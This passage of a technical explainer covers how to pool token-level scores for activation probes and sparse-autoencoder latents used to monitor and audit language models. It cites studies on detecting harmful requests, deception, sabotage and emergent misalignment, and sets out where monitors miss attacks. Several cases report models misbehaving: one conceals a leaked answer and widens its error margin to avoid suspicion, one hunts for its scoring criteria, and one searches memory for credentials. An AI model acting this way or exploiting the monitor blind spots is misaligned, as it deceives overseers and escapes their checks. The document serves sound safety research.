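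The rolling average is safer for very long texts. A harmless text of a million tokens contains ten spikes on average, and about 54 percent of such texts contain enough spikes to raise the mean of the top ten to 5. Two spikes would fall within ten tokens of each other in fewer than one such text in 1,000. This assumes that spikes are independent, which is optimistic because a word that causes a spike may appear again in the next sentence.

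Softmax weighting also dilutes the passage as the text gets longer. The long harmful text scores 0.16, less than the short harmless text with a spike, so no single threshold separates harmful from harmless text at both lengths. Attention weighting has the same weakness. If each harmful token has 1,000 times the weight of any other token, the weighted mean is 4.2 in a text of 2,000 tokens but 0.15 in a text of a million.

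### Evidence throughout a text or at its end

The mean is a good choice when most of a text contains some evidence. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes for Llama 3.3 70B to detect high-stakes conversations, in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. They trained the probes on about 8,000 short texts written by GPT-4o, then tested them on six other datasets, including medical records and conversations with chatbots. None of the texts was longer than about 4,000 tokens.

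The mean, softmax and attention rules did best, with only small differences between them, and the last token did consistently badly. The researchers think this is because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. The maximum and the highest rolling average nearly matched the best rules only on a set of doctor-patient conversations, where a few specific words may have been enough.

Single words can also cause false alarms, even with attention weighting. The attention probe classified a question about picking up a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and stopped doing so when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

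Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that the best rule depends on where the evidence is. They compared the mean, the last token and attention weighting on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. On high-stakes conversations, the best probe using the mean reached an AUROC (the same as AUC in the previous section) of 0.774, compared with 0.755 for the attention probe and about 0.69 for the two last-token probes.

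The ranking of the probes changed for sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false belief. A last-token probe did best on the test set, with an AUROC of 0.879, and the two probes that used the mean did worst. The replies in this dataset all follow a template and differ mainly in the final words, so averaging diluted the difference. The attention probe stayed competitive because it could give the answer more weight. In one example, a single answer token received 38 percent of the total weight.

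For detecting deception, the test's similarity to the training data mattered more than the choice of statistic. A probe using the mean scored 0.992 on a test where, as in training, only the instructions made a reply deceptive. On a role-playing test where the replies themselves differed, the best score was 0.706. Bajwa and Poesio report that an earlier probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research scored 0.964 on the role-playing data. That probe used Llama 3.3 70B, and they suggest that the model's size explains the gap.

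Training a probe with one rule and using it with another can also be a mistake. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) trained directions on last tokens and then took the maximum over all tokens. This was worse than reading the last token in all six cases, by up to 0.10 AUROC. According to the paper, a direction trained on last tokens may not work on other tokens, so the result isn't evidence against a maximum trained on every token.

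How well the maximum works also depends on what it is applied to. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) studied how to detect hallucinations, false statements that a model makes up. Taking the maximum of each raw activation over the tokens did worse than taking the mean in nine of twelve settings. When a small network first converted each token's activations into learned features, the maximum did better in all twelve.

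Results on synthetic text may not carry over to text from real users. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers on SAE latents to recognize harmful prompts about biological weapons. Taking each latent's maximum over the prompt worked better on synthetic prompts, but reading the last token worked better on human-written ones. The researchers call the work preliminary and aren't sure why the results differed. One possibility is that the maximum gave the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt, which made it easier to overfit the synthetic data. A developer should compare statistics on text that resembles the traffic the monitor will see.

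### Brief events in long inputs

A harmful request may take up only a sentence of a prompt that contains a whole book or codebase. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained a probe on the mean activations of about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. With the mean, the probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested. They then kept the probe but changed the rule to the highest value of an exponential moving average:

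average at token *t* = 0.5 × score at token *t* + 0.5 × average at token *t* − 1

The probe now performed about as well as separate classifiers that use 2 to 9 percent as much compute as the monitored model. This rule only partly protects against spikes, because the newest token always has half the weight. In the example above, a single spike would raise the average to 2.55, compared with 0.59 for a ten-token rolling average.

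Another of their probes improved on the last-token rule. The researchers added a question to the end of each prompt, asking whether the prompt contained harmful biological information, and the probe read the question's last token. This worked about as well as the moving average but took more computation, because the model had to process the extra tokens.

The clearest test of long inputs comes from Google DeepMind. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on 3,175 examples, none of them long, to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. They then made long test prompts by combining harmless or harmful requests with code from public repositories. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. These are some of the error rates:

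| Rule | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 13.7% |
| Attention-weighted mean | 0% | 87.9% | 10.0% |
| Highest exponential moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 11.4% |
| Maximum | 7.8% | 0.4% | 15.3% |
| Highest rolling average, with attention weights | 1.2% | 3.0% | 8.6% |

All five rules missed similar shares of the short attacks, so testing on short prompts would have done little to reveal the failures on long ones. The mean and the attention rule missed most of the long attacks, as expected from dilution. According to the paper, attention weighting causes too many false alarms on long inputs, but in these results it caused none and missed nearly nine attacks in ten.

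These probes differ in more than their rules. The first and third are linear, while the others first pass the activations through a small network, and the maximum probe sums the maxima from several trained directions. Even among five versions that used a maximum, the share of long harmless prompts flagged ranged from 1.9 to 82 percent.

For their further experiments, Kramár and colleagues chose the last rule in the table, which averages over ten tokens at a time. This rule missed 26 percent of attacks that developed over several turns, while the exponential moving average missed 5 percent. But the moving average also flagged 75 percent of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity, compared with 11 percent for the chosen rule.

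Training on long prompts also largely solved the problem. An attention probe trained this way missed 1.3 percent of long attacks and flagged 1.2 percent of long harmless prompts, but cost 22 times as much to train. Short texts similar to the training data may need neither solution. On nine public datasets, attention, maximum and rolling-average probes for the language model Gemma 2 9B all had a median AUROC of about 0.98.

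A monitor that judges one passage at a time can use the maximum more safely. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) scores each entity in an answer, such as a person's name, by its highest-scoring token. An entity has only a few tokens however long the answer is, so the risk of wrongly flagging a given entity doesn't grow with the answer's length.

### Strict limits on false alarms

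If each of *N* parts of a text independently has a probability *p* of causing a false alarm, the probability that a maximum wrongly flags the whole text is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) studies a detector for malicious instructions hidden in documents. It calculates that a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per window of text becomes 98 percent for a document with 402 windows. With a fixed threshold, the measured false-alarm rate rose from 6 percent for 20-word documents to 31 percent for 100-word documents. The AUROC stayed at 0.9999 or above, so the detector could still separate harmful documents from harmless ones of the same length, but the threshold was wrong.

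One remedy is to raise the threshold for longer texts. To keep false alarms at 1 percent, a maximum over 2,000 tokens needs a threshold that only about one harmless token in 200,000 exceeds. For 100,000 tokens, only one in 10 million can exceed it, so a developer would need hundreds of millions of harmless tokens to estimate the threshold well. A threshold that high will also miss weaker signs of harm. Averaging over a short window partly avoids these problems by reducing the spikes.

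A single false-alarm rate for all traffic can hide a higher rate on long responses. *TRACE* (2026) divided safe responses into five groups by length and tested two detectors that score a response as the model writes it. On one dataset, most of the false alarms from both detectors were in the group with the longest responses. Developers should report false alarms separately for short and long conversations.

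A high AUROC doesn't guarantee good performance under a strict limit on false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) used a probe with an AUROC of 0.979 to detect falsification by AI agents. The probe caught 56.8 percent of the transcripts that contained falsification when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2 percent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 percent when the threshold allowed 1 percent.

Even a 1 percent false-alarm rate is too high for many uses. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43 percent of high-stakes conversations at that rate, and their best language-model monitor caught 55 percent. If 100 of a million conversations were harmful, a monitor with the probe's error rates would catch 43 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Because attacks are rare, Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks when they set their thresholds.

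Newer probes can outperform language-model monitors when false alarms must be rare. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes for detecting sabotage by AI agents at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. For every agent tested, the best probe flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than the language model Kimi K3 did as a monitor. The difference was 25 to 28 percentage points for the largest Qwen3.5 model.

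Developers can tolerate more false alarms from a probe if it only selects conversations for a more expensive monitor to check. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges of most combinations overlapped. The probe's pooling rule should favor catching harmful conversations, because the monitor can dismiss false alarms but never checks conversations the probe doesn't flag.

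Anthropic built a two-stage system of this kind for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a linear probe that scores every token as the model writes. A monitor that can intervene at any token effectively takes a maximum over time, so one chance spike could block a harmless answer. To prevent this, the researchers trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens. In use, they replaced this average with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number.

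They also changed how they trained the probe on labels. Each label applies to a whole conversation, but two conversations can begin identically and only one become harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a probability of 50 percent throughout the shared beginning, even though nothing harmful has happened yet. They therefore gave more weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so the harmless beginning of a harmful conversation had almost no effect on training. Averaging and weighting each improved detection, and the two together worked best.

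In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent. Because nearly all of the traffic is harmless, the false-alarm rate can't be much higher than 0.05 percent. However, the flag rate doesn't measure how many harmful conversations the system missed.

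## Choosing a statistic for auditing a model

An auditor has more time than a monitor, which must evaluate every conversation quickly using a unit that someone has already chosen. But the auditor often doesn't know which unit to look at, or even what is wrong with the model. Auditors may compare two models to see what changed, search one model for a hidden behavior, or change a unit's activation to test what it does. A statistic that works well for one of these tasks can fail at another.

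### Comparing models or sets of transcripts

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model, which means training it further on a small dataset, and an auditor wants to know which latents changed. The old and new versions each write 1,000 transcripts of 500 tokens. Three latents change as follows:

- A style latent gives 1 on a fifth of the tokens in every transcript before fine-tuning, and 1.5 on a fifth of them afterward.
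- A question latent gives 2 on ten tokens of any transcript in which the model asks the user a question. That happens in 10 percent of transcripts before and 40 percent afterward.
- A trigger latent is never active before. Afterward, it gives 20 on five tokens in each of two transcripts, where a rare phrase sets off a harmful reply.

| Latent | Change in mean | Change in share of transcripts with any activation | Change in maximum |
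|---|---|---|---|
| Style | +0.10 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Question | +0.012 | +30 points | 0 |
| Trigger | +0.0004 | +0.2 points | +20 |

Each statistic ranks a different latent first. The mean difference ranks the style latent above the trigger latent because the style latent is active on 100,000 tokens and the trigger latent on only ten. In an SAE with 2 million latents, the trigger latent would miss a shortlist of the top 1,000 by mean difference if the mean activations of just 2,000 latents, or one in a thousand, rose by more than 0.0004 for unrelated reasons.

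Ranking latents by their maximum puts the trigger latent first, but it also produces many false leads. A latent that gives 20 on one token in 500,000 in both versions has a 23 percent chance of being active at least once in the new transcripts and never in the old ones. Its maximum would then seem to rise by 20 although nothing had changed. An SAE can have thousands of latents this rare. The auditor can check the leads on a second set of transcripts of the same size, where the trigger latent would show the same rise 86 percent of the time and the unchanged latent 23 percent.

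### Persona latents in misaligned models

The best-known audit of this kind, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), used the mean difference. It studied models that OpenAI had fine-tuned on narrow sets of bad answers, such as insecure code or wrong car repair advice. These models also began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment.

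The researchers ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning. For each of 2.1 million SAE latents, they averaged the activation over all tokens outside the system message, which contains the developer's instructions. They then subtracted the average before fine-tuning from the average after it. They kept the 1,000 latents with the largest increases and steered the model with each. Ten of these controlled the misaligned behavior most strongly.

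Ranking latents by mean difference produced a good shortlist but ordered it poorly. Of the ten most effective latents, the strongest, called the "toxic persona" latent, had the tenth-largest increase in mean activation. The other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd, and six of the ten were outside the top 100. An auditor with time to test only a few dozen latents would have missed most of them.

The mean suited this audit for two reasons. Many of the ten latents respond to a property of a long passage, such as sarcasm, so they are active on many tokens. Fine-tuning had also changed the models' answers to many of the test prompts. Neither reason would apply to a latent that responds to a rare trigger.

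Wang and colleagues instead used the toxic persona latent's maximum activation to classify individual prompts. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) ask the model to play an unscrupulous character. The maximum activation separated these jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with 0.93.

The increase in the latent's mean activation also separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones perfectly in the main experiments. It was visible even when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad and the model still gave no misaligned answers in the standard test. But low activation of this latent doesn't rule out misaligned answers, because some models fine-tuned on human-written data gave them even though the latent was not very active. The researchers think those answers have a different cause, since the models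 were also often incoherent.

The audit was easier than most because the researchers already knew about the behavior and had prompts that produced it. They therefore repeated the ranking without those prompts, using 100 random examples from each of nine fine-tuning datasets. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th, and three latents for sarcasm were also in the top 100. Two of the original ten dropped out of the top 1,000. An auditor could have found the main latents by reading the examples that most strongly activated each latent on the list. But without an example of the behavior, the auditor couldn't have used steering to test which latents caused it.

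Auditors should also examine the largest decreases in mean activation, which can show what the model has lost. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the latents whose mean activation fell most after the same kind of fine-tuning. Several represent a helpful assistant, and steering experiments linked them to aligned behavior.

### Removing irrelevant differences

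Many latents change only because the fine-tuning data covers a particular subject. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) accounts for this by comparing the misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good answers from the same field, instead of with the original model. Suppose bad medical advice raises a medicine latent by 0.30 and a malice latent by 0.05, while good medical advice raises them by 0.29 and 0. The medicine latent ranks first when the baseline is the original model, but the malice latent ranks first when the baseline is the model trained on good advice, because the differences are then 0.01 for medicine and 0.05 for malice. The study takes the 200 largest increases and the 200 largest decreases in each field, and prioritizes latents that appear in several fields.

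A latent can become more active without causing the behavior being audited. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, compared the mean difference with attribution, a gradient-based estimate of a latent's effect on the output. They collected 35 pairs of answers from one misaligned model, each with a misaligned and an aligned answer to the same prompt, and ranked latents by how much their attribution differed between the two.

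More of the top 100 latents by attribution than by mean difference could steer a model toward or away from misalignment, and the latents chosen by attribution had a larger average effect. The same was true for a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. One latent ranked first by attribution for both models. Heated political arguments activate it most strongly, and steering with it made answers provocative and aggressive.

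Attribution needs only one model, but it requires examples of the behavior. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can still use the mean difference, which needs a second model but no examples.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect the mean difference to find even fewer relevant latents after broader training, in which a model learns many things at once. The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 supports this. Anthropic's researchers compared how much each latent's activation changed over post-training (everything after the initial training on text) with the latent's effect on behavior when they steered with it, and had difficulty finding a clear correlation. A latent's effect also often changed during training, so it could affect behavior differently even if its activation stayed the same.

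### Counting documents instead of averaging

The share of documents in which a latent is active is a good statistic for describing differences in ordinary behavior. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used it to compare texts from different models. They ran all the texts through one reader model, Llama 3.3 70B, so they didn't need access to the models that wrote them. For each latent, they took the maximum activation over each document's tokens, reduced it to active or inactive, and compared the share of active documents between datasets.

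In tests with known differences, such as film descriptions from different genres, the top five latents matched the true difference with an average score of 0.75 to 0.8, where 1 means the same and 0.5 means related. The method also suggested that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other models. A language model that checked the answers estimated the difference at 20 percentage points.

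Counting documents prevents one long text from dominating the result, but it gives an activation of 0.01 the same weight as an activation of 20. It also ranks the trigger latent in the example far below the question latent. Jiang and colleagues have a second statistic that suits rare triggers better, because it measures whether two latents are active in the same documents:

NPMI = log(P(both) / (P(first) × P(second))) / (−log P(both))

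Normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) compares the share of documents in which two latents are both active with the share expected if they were independent. It is 0 if the latents are independent and 1 if they are only ever active together. Suppose one latent responds to a trigger phrase, another responds to the harmful reply, and both are active in the same two of 1,000 documents. Their NPMI is 1. Two common latents that are each active in 40 percent of documents, and together in 30 percent, have an NPMI of only 0.52.

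The researchers looked for pairs with a high NPMI and dissimilar labels, since related concepts such as "dog" and "pet" are expected to occur together. When they added ten artificial texts with an odd combination, such as Croatian with many emojis, to a collection of ordinary documents, the method found the combination. A language model asked to find correlations in the same collection found it only some of the time. In the training data of the language model Tulu 3, the researchers found that math prompts in a particular format occurred with the phrase "I hope it is correct", and the model had learned to produce that phrase.

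Two very rare latents can get a perfect NPMI by coincidence. If 5,000 latents are each active in one random document out of 1,000, about 12,500 pairs will share their only document and score 1. Requiring at least five active documents for each latent almost eliminates these coincidences, because two latents with five active documents each would share all five by chance in only about one in 8 trillion pairs. But this rule would also remove the trigger that occurs in only two documents, so the auditor would need a larger sample to find it.

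### Comparing models with a shared set of latents

All these comparisons apply one SAE to every text or model. If two models differ too much, an SAE trained on one may not fit the other. A crosscoder instead learns a single set of latents for both models, with a separate output direction for each model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) classifies each latent by a ratio that is near 1 if the latent belongs to the original model and near 0.5 if the two models share it. This ratio compares what the models represent rather than how active a latent is on a particular set of prompts.

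*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends this to models with different architectures, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. It trains each crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from web pages and chats, then uses steering to test latents whose descriptions suggest a difference in behavior. Frequency still matters, because a crosscoder learns to reconstruct its training data. If a trigger never appears in that data, learning a latent for it would not reduce the training loss.

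### Searching for a hidden behavior

When an auditor searches a model for a behavior such as deception, strong activations are good leads because one clear transcript is enough to show that the behavior occurs. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used each latent's maximum activation over a transcript. Researchers first used pairs of contrasting texts to find latents for concepts such as deception, cheating on tasks and distress. They then sampled transcripts from post-training and flagged those whose maximum was in the top 1 percent of a reference set.

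An automated system based on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the latent was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction. People then read the most worrying groups. In one transcript, a latent for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria that would determine its score.

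The extra filtering is necessary because a relative threshold flags transcripts even when nothing is wrong. If the new transcripts resemble the reference set, each latent flags 1 percent of them. With 50 independent latents, about 40 percent of transcripts would get at least one flag. The number of flags therefore doesn't measure how common a behavior is.

Reading every active latent in a transcript isn't practical, because a long transcript can have millions of activations. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson describe preliminary work in which they average a layer's activations over each turn of a conversation and train an SAE on the averages, so each turn has only one set of active latents.

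In one example, a model was asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it and answered 95. The strongest latents of an ordinary SAE were about numbers and arithmetic, while the strongest latent of the turn-averaged SAE was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the turn-averaged latents as a description of a turn 77 percent of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten only 74 percent of the time with these latents, compared with 95 percent with ordinary ones. Averaging preserves the general character of a turn but loses specific words, so the maximum over tokens is still the better choice when an auditor is looking for a trigger phrase.

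### What an empty search can show

An auditor who finds no activation can calculate how common activations might still be. If a unit is active on a share *p* of inputs, the probability that *n* random inputs include no activation is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 0.05. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to e^(−*np*), so *np* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and

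upper bound ≈ 3 / *n*

| Random inputs, none active | Upper bound | Possible cases in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |

A unit that never activates in a thousand transcripts could still be active in tens of thousands of real conversations. If it activates in one of *n* transcripts instead of none, the 95% upper confidence bound on its activation rate rises to about 4.7 / *n*.

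The inputs also have to be independent. A thousand transcripts of 500 tokens each count as 1,000 inputs, not 500,000, because tokens from the same transcript tend to be about the same thing. The sample must come from the traffic the auditor cares about. If the behavior depends on a password that only an attacker knows, ordinary conversations will never contain it, so a bound computed from them doesn't apply to the attacker's prompts.

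The bound also applies only to the unit's activation, not to the behavior it is supposed to detect. If the unit activates in a fraction *r* of the cases where the behavior occurs (its recall), the bound on the behavior is 3 / (*rn*). With a recall of 0.2, which Tian and colleagues found for some latents with convincing descriptions, 1,000 transcripts with no activation give a bound of 1.5 percent instead of 0.3 percent. If the unit's recall is unknown, there is no useful bound on the behavior.

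The system card for Claude Mythos Preview contains an example of reasoning from inactive latents. An early version of the model was told not to read certain database records, but one of its searches was too broad and returned the answer to its task. The model submitted that answer without disclosing where it came from, and widened the stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. No worrying latent was active when the model wrote the search, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the search was an accident. Latents for cheating became strongly active once the answer appeared, so they could respond in this setting. Their earlier inactivity is therefore better evidence of an accident than it would be in a transcript where they were never active, but it doesn't rule out an intention that those latents fail to detect.

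Choosing prompts that are likely to produce the behavior is often better than collecting more random ones. If a behavior occurs in one ordinary conversation in 100,000, an auditor needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. If targeted prompts raise the rate to one in 100, about 300 are enough. Wang and colleagues found that latents separated aligned from misaligned models better on prompts chosen to produce misaligned answers than on unrelated instructions. But targeted prompts can't show how common the behavior is in normal use.

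### Choosing a value to replace an activation

Once an auditor has a label for a unit, they can test it by changing the unit's activation and checking whether the output changes as the label predicts. To remove a unit's information, they have to replace its activation with another value, and choosing that value again requires a summary statistic.

Suppose a neuron gives 3 on 90 percent of inputs and 13 on the 10 percent that show a concept. Its mean is 4.

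| Replacement | Change on inputs without the concept | Average size of change on all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −3 | 4.0 |
| Mean (4) | +1 | 1.8 |
| Value from a random input | +10 a tenth of the time, otherwise 0 | 1.8 |
| Most common value (3) | 0 | 1.0 |

The neuron is never at zero, so setting it to zero disturbs the network even on inputs unrelated to the concept. Later layers may then do worse because they receive an unfamiliar value, which the auditor could mistake for evidence that the neuron matters. Setting the neuron to its most common value leaves its activation unchanged on ordinary inputs. Resampling, which replaces the activation with one from another input, always gives a realistic value for this neuron, but that value sometimes signals a concept that the current input doesn't contain.

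If large changes count for more, the mean looks better than the most common value, because its average squared change is 9 rather than 10. But some neurons have two common values, and the mean can then fall between them, at a value the neuron rarely takes. For most SAE latents, the most common value is zero, so there is no choice to make between these two replacements.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared these options in three language models and one image model, all small by current standards. They call replacement with the most common value peak ablation. They studied neurons in attention layers, which have no function such as ReLU that sets negative values to zero, and replaced randomly chosen neurons in steps of 10 percent. Any constant removes all of a neuron's information about the input, so they attribute differences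 between constants to the disturbance each one causes. The table shows the percentage of tokens that two of the models predicted correctly:

| Replacement | Mistral 7B, 50% replaced | Mistral 7B, 90% replaced | RoBERTa, 50% replaced | RoBERTa, 90% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common value | 51.3 | 11.7 | 52.6 | 6.4 |
| Mean | 49.7 | 10.8 | 51.1 | 10.5 |
| Zero | 48.0 | 9.5 | 48.7 | 11.2 |
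| Values from random tokens | 26.1 | 7.4 | 24.8 | 7.6 |

With no neurons replaced, Mistral was right 60.1 percent of the time and RoBERTa 73.0 percent. Replacing activations with their most common value usually did the least damage, but it was only slightly better than using the mean, and it did worse than the other three methods in the table when 90 percent of RoBERTa's neurons were replaced. In the image model, results did not differ significantly among the three constants. Pochinkov and colleagues attribute the similarity to most of these neurons having activations roughly symmetrical around zero.

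Resampling did much worse at 50 percent, but this experiment took its values from meaningless inputs, such as random characters, tokens and pixels, or from text that another model had generated. It doesn't show that values from ordinary text would do as badly. Replacing half of a model's attention neurons is also very different from replacing the one unit an auditor wants to test. For a single unit, it makes sense to plot the activations first, and to use more than one replacement if the common values are far from zero.

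The reference value matters for attribution too. Dupre la Tour and Mossing estimated the effect of moving each latent's direction to its average over a large set of prompts. If they had used zero instead, a direction with a high but constant activation could have received a large score without being related to the behavior.

### Turning a latent up

Auditors can also raise an activation to see whether the behavior named in the label appears. One common method adds a multiple of the latent's maximum to the model's activations:

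new activations = old activations + *α* × maximum × latent's direction

Suppose a latent usually gives about 2 when it is active, and its maximum over a million tokens is 20. Even with *α* = 1, the method adds ten times the usual activation. With *α* = 5, it adds 100, five times the maximum in the sample. The effect may then show how the network responds to an abnormal input rather than what the latent does in ordinary text.

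The maximum also depends on the amount of data. If a larger sample contained one token with an activation of 40, the same *α* would steer twice as strongly. Two studies that both steer at "twice the maximum" may therefore be steering at quite different strengths.

Wang and colleagues instead measured steering strength relative to the typical size of the whole layer's activations. They first tried every candidate at a strength of 0.4. For the 40 latents with the strongest effect, they then tested strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and used the highest at which at most 10 percent of answers were incoherent. The shared scale makes strengths comparable between latents, but the procedure selects for strong effects and doesn't keep a latent within its normal range.

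Stronger steering can reverse a result. In one transcript, Claude Mythos Preview lacked the credentials for a task and searched the computer's memory for them. Anthropic found that a latent for "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Turning the latent up made the model search less because the model began to refuse the task as unsafe. Turning it down also reduced the search, because the model didn't consider looking in memory and tried ordinary methods instead. In some other settings, moderate steering made a bad action more common, while stronger steering made it rarer.

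An auditor who tested only one high steering strength could wrongly conclude that this latent has nothing to do with risky actions, or that it prevents them. It is safer to test several strengths in both directions, starting with values the latent reaches in normal text, and to read the outputs as well as count them. Steering with random directions at the same strengths shows how much of the effect comes simply from disturbing the model.

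### Interpretability scores and steering

A good interpretability score is a weak guide to whether an SAE will be useful for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* evaluated 90 SAEs trained on three language models, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity. The interpretability score came from a detection test like the one described earlier. For the steering score, another model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, so an answer that repeated the concept endlessly but made no sense scored near zero.

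Kendall's rank correlation between the two scores, which compares SAEs in pairs, was 0.30. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65 percent of the time. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54. It was slightly negative for the two least sparse groups, but with only 15 SAEs in each group, those values could easily be due to chance.

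The study then selected latents by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. It measured confidence as the average of −log(probability) over those tokens, where a lower value means more confidence. This raised steering scores by an average of 53 percent over the best earlier selection method. The gain from selecting latents was almost unrelated to an SAE's interpretability. But the study compared whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether a well-described latent steers better than a poorly described one in the same SAE.
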